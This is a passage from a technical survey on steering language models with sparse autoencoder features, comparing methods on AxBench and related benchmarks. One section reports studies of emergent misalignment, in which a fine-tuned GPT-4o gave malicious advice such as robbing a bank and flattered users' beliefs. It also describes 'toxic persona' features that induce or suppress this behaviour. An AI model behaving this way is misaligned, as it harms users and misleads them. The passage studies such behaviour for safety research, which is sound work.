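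Difference-in-means used the same 144 texts as ReFT-r1, but only to compute averages, and it scored 0.07 higher than the SAE. ReFT-r1 gained another 0.30 by adjusting its direction until the model produced the right kind of text. So labelled examples account for about a fifth of the gap between the SAE and ReFT-r1, and training on the output accounts for the rest. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a later and broader evaluation of 23 methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* Methods that learn their edit by training generally did better than those that compute it from activations or take it from a dictionary. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing in the computed and dictionary methods constrains what the edit does to the output.

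ReFT-r1 has an advantage that might not carry over to other uses, such as making a model less sycophantic. It is trained on answers that follow an instruction and also bring in a given concept, which is almost exactly what gets a high score from the judge.

The AxBench comparison doesn't include edits to several SAE features at once, so it doesn't settle whether a group of features would do better than one. ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and the SAE method all steer along a single direction. But a single direction in the residual stream can be the sum of many decoder directions, and the one that ReFT-r1 finds may well be such a sum.

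### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench also measures detection, meaning how well a method can tell texts with the concept from texts without it. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

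SAE features did poorly here too, averaging 0.695, even though a feature's label is supposed to describe when it is active. Wu and colleagues then ignored the features' labels and chose the feature from the dictionary that best separated the positive training texts from the negative ones.

| How the feature was chosen | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| By its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
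| By how well it separates labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Detection became much better, but steering did not improve, and its small drop is too close to the sampling error to be meaningful. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept well, though the published labels had often pointed to a different one. Turning up the feature that tracked the concept was no better at making the model write about it than turning up the labelled feature.

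Difference-in-means, which doesn't use an SAE, shows a similar gap between detection and steering. Wu and colleagues rank it among the best methods for detection, but its steering score is less than half of ReFT-r1's.

One reason for the gap is that detection depends on the encoder, while steering depends on the decoder direction. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues ablated would detect apostrophes very well, but turning it up probably wouldn't produce more of them, because it mainly promotes the "s" that follows.

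This result also suggests that bad labels were not the only problem. If the labels had merely named concepts that their features did not respond to, choosing features that do respond should have fixed the steering as well. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had more success with features chosen mainly by their activity on tagged posts, perhaps partly because they kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of their 500 concepts, including any that the dictionary represents badly.

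### Who benefits from using the SAEs' own labels

AxBench takes its concepts from the SAEs, which seems to give them an advantage. A developer's list of properties would almost certainly include some for which the SAEs have no feature, and AxBench doesn't test any such properties.

But the labels are often shallow, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The language model that wrote them may have described the surface of the passages it saw and missed what they had in common. Such mistakes hurt the SAE method much more than the other methods. The steering prompt, the training texts for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, and the judge's rating are all based on the label. If the label is wrong, those four methods still steer toward what the judge rates. The SAE feature was fixed before the label was written, so it steers toward something else.

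A low score can therefore reflect a poor label rather than a poor feature. In an example from their own tag-based labels, Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature labelled "equipment" and gave the model a prompt about greener holidays. The model wrote about shoes, advising the reader to wear the pair they have and to buy from sustainable brands. The judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. Steering clearly affected the answer, and "footwear" or "sports gear" might have been a better label for the feature, although one answer is not enough to tell.

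With their own labels and selection, Jørgensen and Hansen brought single features close to AxBench's LoRA score, though still below prompting. Some of that gain probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also improved with their labels. The rating for the concept alone is more informative, and on that rating they closed most of the gap between feature steering and prompting.

The SAE method also has a smaller disadvantage. The SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model were trained on the base version, but the test uses the chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions. The chat version's activations may differ from those the SAEs were trained on.

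### How far to trust the judge

Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people, each of whom rated 30 steered answers from six methods. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. Yang and colleagues, who use the same judge, take this as support for it. The judge does seem about as good as another person. But a correlation of 0.57 means one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in another's, so people don't agree very well on whether a steered answer succeeded.

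Vague concepts are probably part of the problem. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared a model judge with human ratings on 432 steered answers and found a much higher correlation, 0.87 overall. The correlation was 0.95 for the most fine-grained concepts, which leave less room for interpretation, and 0.83 for the coarsest.

Averaging over thousands of answers reduces the effect of random disagreement between judges. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges from different companies compared steered answers with unsteered ones in 7,200 cases. Their estimates of the main method's overall improvement were nearly identical, at 15.25% and 15.42%, but they gave the same verdict on individual cases (steered better, unsteered better or a tie) only 59% of the time. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts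 by about as much as changing the judge.

AxBench is much better evidence about methods than about particular features, because each feature's score at a given layer comes from only five answers. If a feature has a one-in-six chance of scoring above 0 on each answer, and the answers are independent, all five will score 0 about 40% of the time, since (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40. Testing whether one specific feature works would require many more answers. The choice of steering strength has the same problem, because it also depends on five answers.

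Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. Jørgensen and Hansen collected answers that seem to contain the concept but got a concept score of 0 from the judge. With an "ornithology" feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, it explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by referring to a hungry horse. Both answers got 1 for fluency and 1 for the instruction, so a concept score of 1 would have raised their overall scores from 0 to 1.

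Errors like these could favour prompting. A prompted model is given the concept's name and is likely to use the same words, whereas a steered model may express the concept indirectly, for example by mentioning sparrows when the concept is ornithology. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with Danish undergraduates. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some of the scales. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another, but the trial was too small to rule that out. However, prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE features, and the judge would have to be wrong very often to produce a gap of that size.

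### Side effects that the score leaves out

AxBench detects off-target effects only if the text becomes less fluent or less relevant to the instruction. It does not check whether steering also changed concepts other than the intended one. For example, steering the "pro-life" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also shifted answers about immigration, but AxBench would not have lowered its score for that as long as the text stayed fluent and relevant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same criticism, describing what AxBench measures as a trade-off with the model's capability.

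When a method fails, the single score also doesn't show which of the three ratings was too low. Yang and colleagues report the ratings separately, for concepts drawn from the same source. This table shows how much each method changed them in the smaller Gemma model, on 50 text concepts with English prompts. Each rating runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
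|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-in-means lowered relevance and fluency each by nearly as much as it raised the concept score. LoRA raised the concept score more than prompting did, but lowered relevance almost three times as much. SAE features are missing from the table because they did not improve the overall score by at least 0.1, the minimum for inclusion. Yang and colleagues used the same steering strength for all concepts, which may have made the SAE result worse than in AxBench.

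They also measured nine side effects that AxBench does not, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and willingness to answer harmful requests. Relevance and fluency brought the total to eleven. A-PSR, a recent method that learns an edit at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, beats prompting on AxBench's own measures. But on the larger Gemma model, it worsened the eleven side-effect scores by an average of 12% of their range. No activation-steering method achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. This remained true under more than 99% of a million weightings of the side effects drawn uniformly at random.

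One of Yang and colleagues' smaller tests suggests that some side effects depend on the concept being steered. At low strengths, a few of the edits slightly improved the model's general knowledge score. When they reversed the direction of these edits, the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss. If small edits only disturbed the model, both directions should have done similar harm.

Most of these eleven measures still concern general abilities. They would show that steering a "baseball" feature had damaged the model's arithmetic, but not that it had also made the model write about cricket. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to measuring such unintended changes. It steers one behaviour at a time and records the change in each of 67 behaviours, which gives a grid much like the one Anthropic built for its 29 features. It first finds how strongly each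 behaviour can be steered before the text degrades, so that a general breakdown is not counted as a side effect. However, it uses difference-in-means directions, so researchers would still have to test SAE features on the same grid to compare the two.

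## Choosing features by their effect on the output

AxBench chose features by their labels or by how well they detected a concept. Neither method involves turning the feature up, and neither led to good steering. An alternative is to turn up each candidate feature briefly, see which words become more likely, and keep only those features that promote words fitting the intended concept.

### Input scores and output scores

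Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that some features mainly respond to what is already in the text, while others mainly influence what the model writes next. They score every feature on each role. Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. The model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They apply that step to the feature's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

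Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 passages that activate the feature and find the token in each where the feature is most active. The input score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score needs an intervention. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. Then they find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, the score is

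P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly the next-token probability of the most likely word on the feature's list. The score suits a feature for a concrete word, but a feature for sarcasm or formality could change the text a great deal and still score low, because no particular next word is typical of it.

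Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the contrast. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after the words "She saw a", the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, the model continued with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair".

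The pattern holds across layers. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. In the first half of the network, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the reverse is true, and in between both scores are low. A feature with an input score of 0 can still detect something. The apostrophe feature, for example, would probably score low because its list would contain the "s" that follows the apostrophe and not the apostrophe.

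A few features score high on both, and steering them has odd effects. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering it made the model repeat "lenses". Another has "mission" at the top, and steering it produced "statement". As with "primary" and "school", the model continued a phrase instead of writing about its subject.

In a first test, Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random instead made no real difference. This test is partly circular because it uses the same token list to choose the features and to judge them. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept without seeing the list.

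### Filtered results on AxBench

Arad and colleagues applied the filter to AxBench's concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the average steering score of the features that pass each threshold.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

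The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain over the published score was already present in the unfiltered run.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled new instructions, or because model judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging is another cause. AxBench scores each answer before averaging, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer covers only the concept (2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction, 2 for fluency) and another follows only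 the instruction (0, 2 and 2). AxBench would score both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score and will often raise it.

The scores for the other methods come from the AxBench paper, so they did not get this benefit. That weakens the conclusion that filtered SAE features compete with supervised methods. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1's published score of 0.401, but the unfiltered features had already almost matched it. At layer 20, the filtered features reached 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630. Prompting scored far higher at both layers, at about 1.07.

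The filter also changes which concepts are scored. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature at a given layer, so rejecting the feature drops the concept from the average. If five of ten concepts score 0.6 and the other five score 0, the average is 0.3. A perfect filter would raise it to 0.6 without improving steering for any concept, while the baselines would still be averaged over all ten. Some of the rejected concepts are probably hard for every method, so a fair comparison would average the baselines over the surviving concepts too. It would be better still to replace each rejected feature with another one for the same concept, as a developer would need to do.

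*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for how many concepts survive filtering. It ranks 500 concept–feature pairs in Gemma 2 2B with different filters and plots the steering score against the share of pairs kept. One filter gives a model judge evidence about both a feature's activations and its effect on the output. The area under its curve was 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2% larger than with no filter, so the output score's area was about 6% smaller than with no filter. This suggests the output score is not a dependable way to pick steerable features. However, the result comes from one layer of one model, and averaging over all degrees of strictness may hide a benefit at the strict end, where Arad and colleagues saw their largest gain.

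### Features matched to human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen went back to choosing features mainly by activation, using the tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking and physics. They count a feature as active on a post if it is active on more than some fraction of the post's tokens. For each feature, they choose the fraction that makes the posts where it is active best match the posts with a given tag.

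Their measure is a calibrated F1 score. Let TP be the number of tagged posts on which the feature is active, FN the tagged posts on which it is inactive, and FP the untagged posts on which it is active. Then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. Here w depends on a constant, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001, and on how common the tag is, which makes rare and common tags comparable. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10.

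For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts carry the tag "baseball". A broad feature is active on 90 of them and on 30 other posts. A narrow one is active on only 60 of them and on 5 others. The ordinary F1 score prefers the broad feature, by 0.82 to 0.73. The calibrated score prefers the narrow one, by 0.57 to 0.37. The heavy penalty also favours a high threshold, so that a match depends on posts that are mainly about the topic and not on those that mention it in passing. Jørgensen and Hansen believe this helps because users often leave out tags for a post's secondary topics. (The ordinary score also turned out to work well once they required at least 50 posts per tag.)

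They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. They chose a strength for each feature using some of its 20 instructions and tested it on the rest. They had tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 tests whether it generalises. Tags from several forums gave average scores similar to LoRA's on AxBench, but the same method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

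Their pipeline required a minimum output score of 0.001, but removing this requirement made only a modest difference. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, especially at layer 17, in the part of the network where output scores are usually close to zero. Some of the conflict comes from the difference in thresholds. At the same threshold, Arad and colleagues gained only 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.03 at layer 31. Their large gain at layer 20 came from a threshold a hundred times higher.

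Matching features to tags may also remove some of the features that the filter is meant to remove. A feature like the one for "primary", which is active on one word, would rarely be active on enough of a post to match any tag. Matching whole posts therefore favours features for topics, and turning up one of these is more likely to produce text about what it represents. Jørgensen and Hansen have some evidence that the matching improves the choice of features as well as their labels. When they restored the selected features' old machine-written labels, these features still steered better than randomly chosen ones.

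However, they were even more selective about concepts than Arad and colleagues, keeping 50 matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features. The result shows that the dictionary contains features that steer well towards the concepts people use to describe them. But a developer with a particular concept in mind can't infer from it how likely the dictionary is to have a good feature for that concept. Requiring 50 posts per tag also favours popular topics, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that an SAE is more likely to learn features for topics that are common in its training data.

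This selection affects the comparison with LoRA. Prompting also improved with their tags and remained ahead, but they did not train LoRA on those tags, so the LoRA score still comes from AxBench's labels. LoRA would probably have improved with clear one-word concepts too.

### Do better-interpreted features steer better?

If the labels were the main problem, SAEs whose features are easier to describe should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models. The SAEs covered five architectures and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). The researchers scored interpretability by how well machine-written labels predicted features' activity on new passages, and steering by AxBench's ratings on 100 features per SAE.

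The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative for those with more than 500 active features. The analysis compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the better-described features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

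Wang, Hu and colleagues also propose an alternative to the output score. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes, using the average log-probability of the most likely candidates. A larger change in either direction gives the feature a higher score, whichever tokens are involved.

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
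|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in this table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. Even 30% may be too high, because they made part of the choice of features after seeing the results. They split the ranked features into tiers, tested the tiers, and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

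They found a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its score, so selection helps interpretable and uninterpretable SAEs about equally. They add that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the features chosen this way, but the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection, as they did before.

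In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) compared activation and steering for individual features by asking ten AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. The agents could write test sentences and see which features the sentences activated, but they could not steer. The best agent's features were almost as good as experts' choices at separating texts with the concept from similar texts without it, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against 98.9. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. The steering score counts only the increase over both the unsteered model and a random direction of the same length, so a general disturbance would not earn points. Some of the expert features came from public collections of steering examples, which gave them an advantage on steering, but AxBench found the same kind of gap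 between detection and steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found a sharper mismatch, in which the features most strongly associated with a task often changed the output in the opposite direction.

The benchmark also shows a drawback of choosing features by their effect on the output. In the task on real estate listings, two agents rejected a broad feature because it was also active on advertisements for other things. Another agent accepted it and got a higher steering score, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

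### Predicting side effects and steering cost

Computing an output score requires a trial intervention on every feature, and the score doesn't measure side effects. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict how a feature will behave from information available before any steering.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models by adding a small multiple of each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Duan measured each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is high if steering the feature changes the model's predictions in the same way in every passage. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the predictions.

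A simple regression then predicted these measurements from facts about each feature, such as how close its decoder direction is to others, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly it points to particular tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and the actual number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. This was clearly better than predicting from how often a feature is active.

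The more practical test took features that were not used to fit the regression and compared those it predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy. The table shows the result for the main version of the regression in each model.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
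| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved on both. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect, while in Gemma the difference was only 4%. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so anyone using this method would have to steer a few hundred features in a new model before making predictions about the rest.

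Duan's collateral measure only roughly captures off-target effects, because it measures how widely an edit spreads and not whether the affected features fit the label. Turning up "baseball" should activate later features for bats and innings, but the measure counts these in the same way as a feature for cricket or French.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, instead predicted how strongly a feature must be steered, measured as the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They considered only features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that had some effect on the output. Their best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours.

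More crowded features tended to have a lower steering cost. At layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and cost was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in the 2-billion-parameter model. It was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict cost among the features that responded. The method was better at separating low-cost features from high-cost ones than at estimating the cost itself.

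Adding one decoder direction also pushes the activation along every direction that overlaps with it. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that a smaller push is enough to cause refusal when the feature's neighbours also promote it. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of features that needed a small push pointed towards refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbours of features that needed a large one. This matters for specificity because what looks like an effective single feature may owe much of its effect to a group of similar ones.

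The same overlap could make steering less specific for features that need only a small push. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that more crowded features disturbed more features in a later layer, with a correlation of 0.47. But a smaller push also limits the damage. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to future work, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Steering every feature in a large dictionary takes too much computation, even if each trial is quick. Researchers at OpenAI therefore shortlisted features by their activations, then steered each one on the list. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

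Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and shortlisted the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They steered the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength, then retested the most promising ones at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This gave them ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, and they worked out what the features meant only after selecting them.

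The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. It ranked only tenth by increase in activation, so choosing the feature with the largest increase would have missed it.

They used the same 44 prompts to make the shortlist, screen it and report the results, which probably makes the selected features look somewhat better than they are. But an effect that works in both directions and in several misaligned models is unlikely to be due to chance. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features in these models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

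Still, a shortlist can leave out the best feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked only at features that had become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined those that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most seems to represent the model's normal role as an assistant. Turning it up restored good behaviour better than steering any other feature, and reduced the misalignment score to below 1%.

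Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the shortlist with one based on estimated effects. They took pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model had given to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much harder it would become for the model to produce an answer if they replaced the activation's component along the feature's direction with its average value. If a is the activation, ā its average, d the decoder direction and g the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, the estimate is

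δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The estimate is large when the direction is strongly present and also makes the answer more likely. One gradient calculation gives the estimate for all two million features, which avoids steering them one at a time. The researchers ranked features by the difference in δ between bad and good answers, then compared the top 100 with the top 100 ranked by difference in activation. More features in the δ group changed the model's behaviour when steered, and the average change was larger.

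They repeated this with a model that endorsed its users' beliefs too readily, and the same feature came first in both rankings. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and unwarranted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long political arguments, and the texts that steering produced as provocative and aggressive. By choosing features for their effect, they had found a powerful one, but it changes at least two kinds of behaviour, and a label based on its activations would describe neither.

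## One feature or many: indirect objects, refusal and output language

OpenAI searched GPT-4o for persona features and found ten that strongly controlled the same misaligned behaviour. If that many features push a model in the same direction, steering with only the best one may miss much of the effect they could have together. Several groups have therefore edited multiple features at once, and the benefit has varied greatly between properties.

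### How one property ends up in several features

The penalty on active features can lead an SAE to split one property across several features. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how French the text is, and the second measures its style, with positive values for news and negative values for chat. French news articles have the activation (1.6, 1.2), and French chat messages have (1.6, −1.2).

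A dictionary with separate features for "French", "news" and "chat" needs two active features to represent French news or French chat. A dictionary with a "French news" feature in direction (0.8, 0.6) and a "French chat" feature in direction (0.8, −0.6) needs only one, with an activation of 2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the texts perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it, an effect called feature splitting.

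A developer who wants to make an answer French by adding 1.6 to the first coordinate now has these options:

| Edit | Change in French | Change in style | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French news" raised by 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| "French chat" raised by 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Both raised by 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Raising both features gives the same on-target effect with a smaller edit, and the side effects cancel. Both features are correctly labelled as French, but each also represents something else.

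Absorption causes a similar problem for ablation. If a "French news" feature has absorbed part of a general "French" feature, a developer has to ablate both to remove French everywhere.

A property can also be spread across layers. An SAE usually covers one layer, and a later layer may restore what an edit removed from an earlier one. Editing features at several layers is one way to avoid this.

### Choosing and weighting a group

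Most multi-feature methods start from two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. They score each feature by how differently it behaves on the two sets, keep the top k, and add up the decoder directions with a weight for each:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

h' = h + λv

If the features and weights are the same for every prompt, v is still a single direction. Comparing one feature with many then means comparing a direction already in the dictionary with one made by combining several of the dictionary's directions.

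Scoring features separately ignores the overlap between them. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, sets the weights jointly instead. The method, DESSIRT, describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active in it. It then estimates how far a given edit would leave the model from the target texts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. For small edits, the part that depends on the weights w is approximately

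J(w) = t·w + ½ wᵀQw

Here t contains the initial effect of each feature on the divergence, and Q describes how the effects curve and interact. The algorithm adds whichever feature lowers J most, recalculates all the weights, and repeats. It also estimates how far each candidate would move the model away from ordinary text, and rejects any candidate whose estimate exceeds a fixed limit.

An invented example shows why recalculating the weights matters. Suppose two features each have an entry of −1 in t, and Q has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the features largely duplicate each other. The first feature alone works best at a weight of 1, which gives J = −0.5. Adding the second at the same weight raises J to −0.2, which is worse. Reducing both weights to 0.56 gives J = −0.56, slightly better than the first feature alone.

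Morise tested the method by having Llama 3.1 8B ask a question about a topic. The steering alone determined which of seven kinds of question the model asked, such as one about causes or alternatives. The best scores for matching the intended kind were above 0.9 out of 1 for four of the seven kinds, and DESSIRT beat an earlier multi-feature method on six. Morise also discusses FGAA, which combines a contrast between texts with a learned estimate of which features an edit will change.

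### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports an early test of how many features an edit needs. GPT-2 Small, an old model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe such a prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. The researchers edited the activations of the attention heads that solve this task. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

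For comparison, they built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object is the average activation over prompts where Mary has that role, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted Mary's vector and added the new name's vector. They compared each edit with a full replacement, which swaps in the whole activation from a prompt with the new name. The supervised edits led to the same prediction as the full replacement more than 80% of the time.

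For the SAEs, a search removed features active on the original prompt and added features active on the new one, to bring the two activations as close together as possible. It could make two, four or six changes in total, with two corresponding to the supervised swap of one vector for another. The search had a considerable advantage because its choice of features was made anew for every prompt and was based on the target activation.

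Editing features from SAEs trained on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it required editing more features than with the supervised dictionary. The results for the subject were mostly unclear because the model's prediction often matched the target without any edit.

Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. They assigned each active feature a share of the reconstruction, with the shares adding up to 1, and summed the shares of the removed features. The most successful SAE edits removed more than the supervised edits, though not everything. SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. Edits using them often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and some removed nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs with decoder directions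 frozen at random starting values, whereas the ordinary task SAEs did much better than the frozen ones.

Feature splitting was part of the problem. In one attention head, the task SAEs spread name order, which has only two values, over ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident meaning. More data might not prevent this, because the researchers showed in a toy model with two clusters of activations that an SAE with enough features can reach a lower training loss than the ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data.

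A second problem was that some properties had hardly any features. The SAEs learned features for many indirect objects but few subjects, even though the same head represents both names and they affect the output about equally. The subjects' vectors are slightly shorter, and more subject features appeared when the researchers shrank the indirect-object part of the activations. If a dictionary has no feature for a property, better selection won't find one.

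These results come from one task, and the researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. The search also minimised the distance between activations, so it may not have picked the features that most affect the output. The results are therefore better evidence that an edit can need several features than evidence of how many it would need with a modern SAE.

### Refusal

For refusal, a single feature can have a very large effect. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this group at 12, tested them on 250 prompts, and picked the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

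The table shows the effects of steering the chosen feature at two strengths. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes attempts to trick the model. GSM8K contains school math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
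| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Steering the feature made the model refuse more often, but it did not make the refusals more selective. The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the feature at 10, and 28 with it at 12. Steering did make the model more resistant to attacks carried out over a long conversation. The success rate of one such attack fell from 56% to 33% at the higher strength, though the safety instruction lowered it to 29% with almost no loss of general ability.

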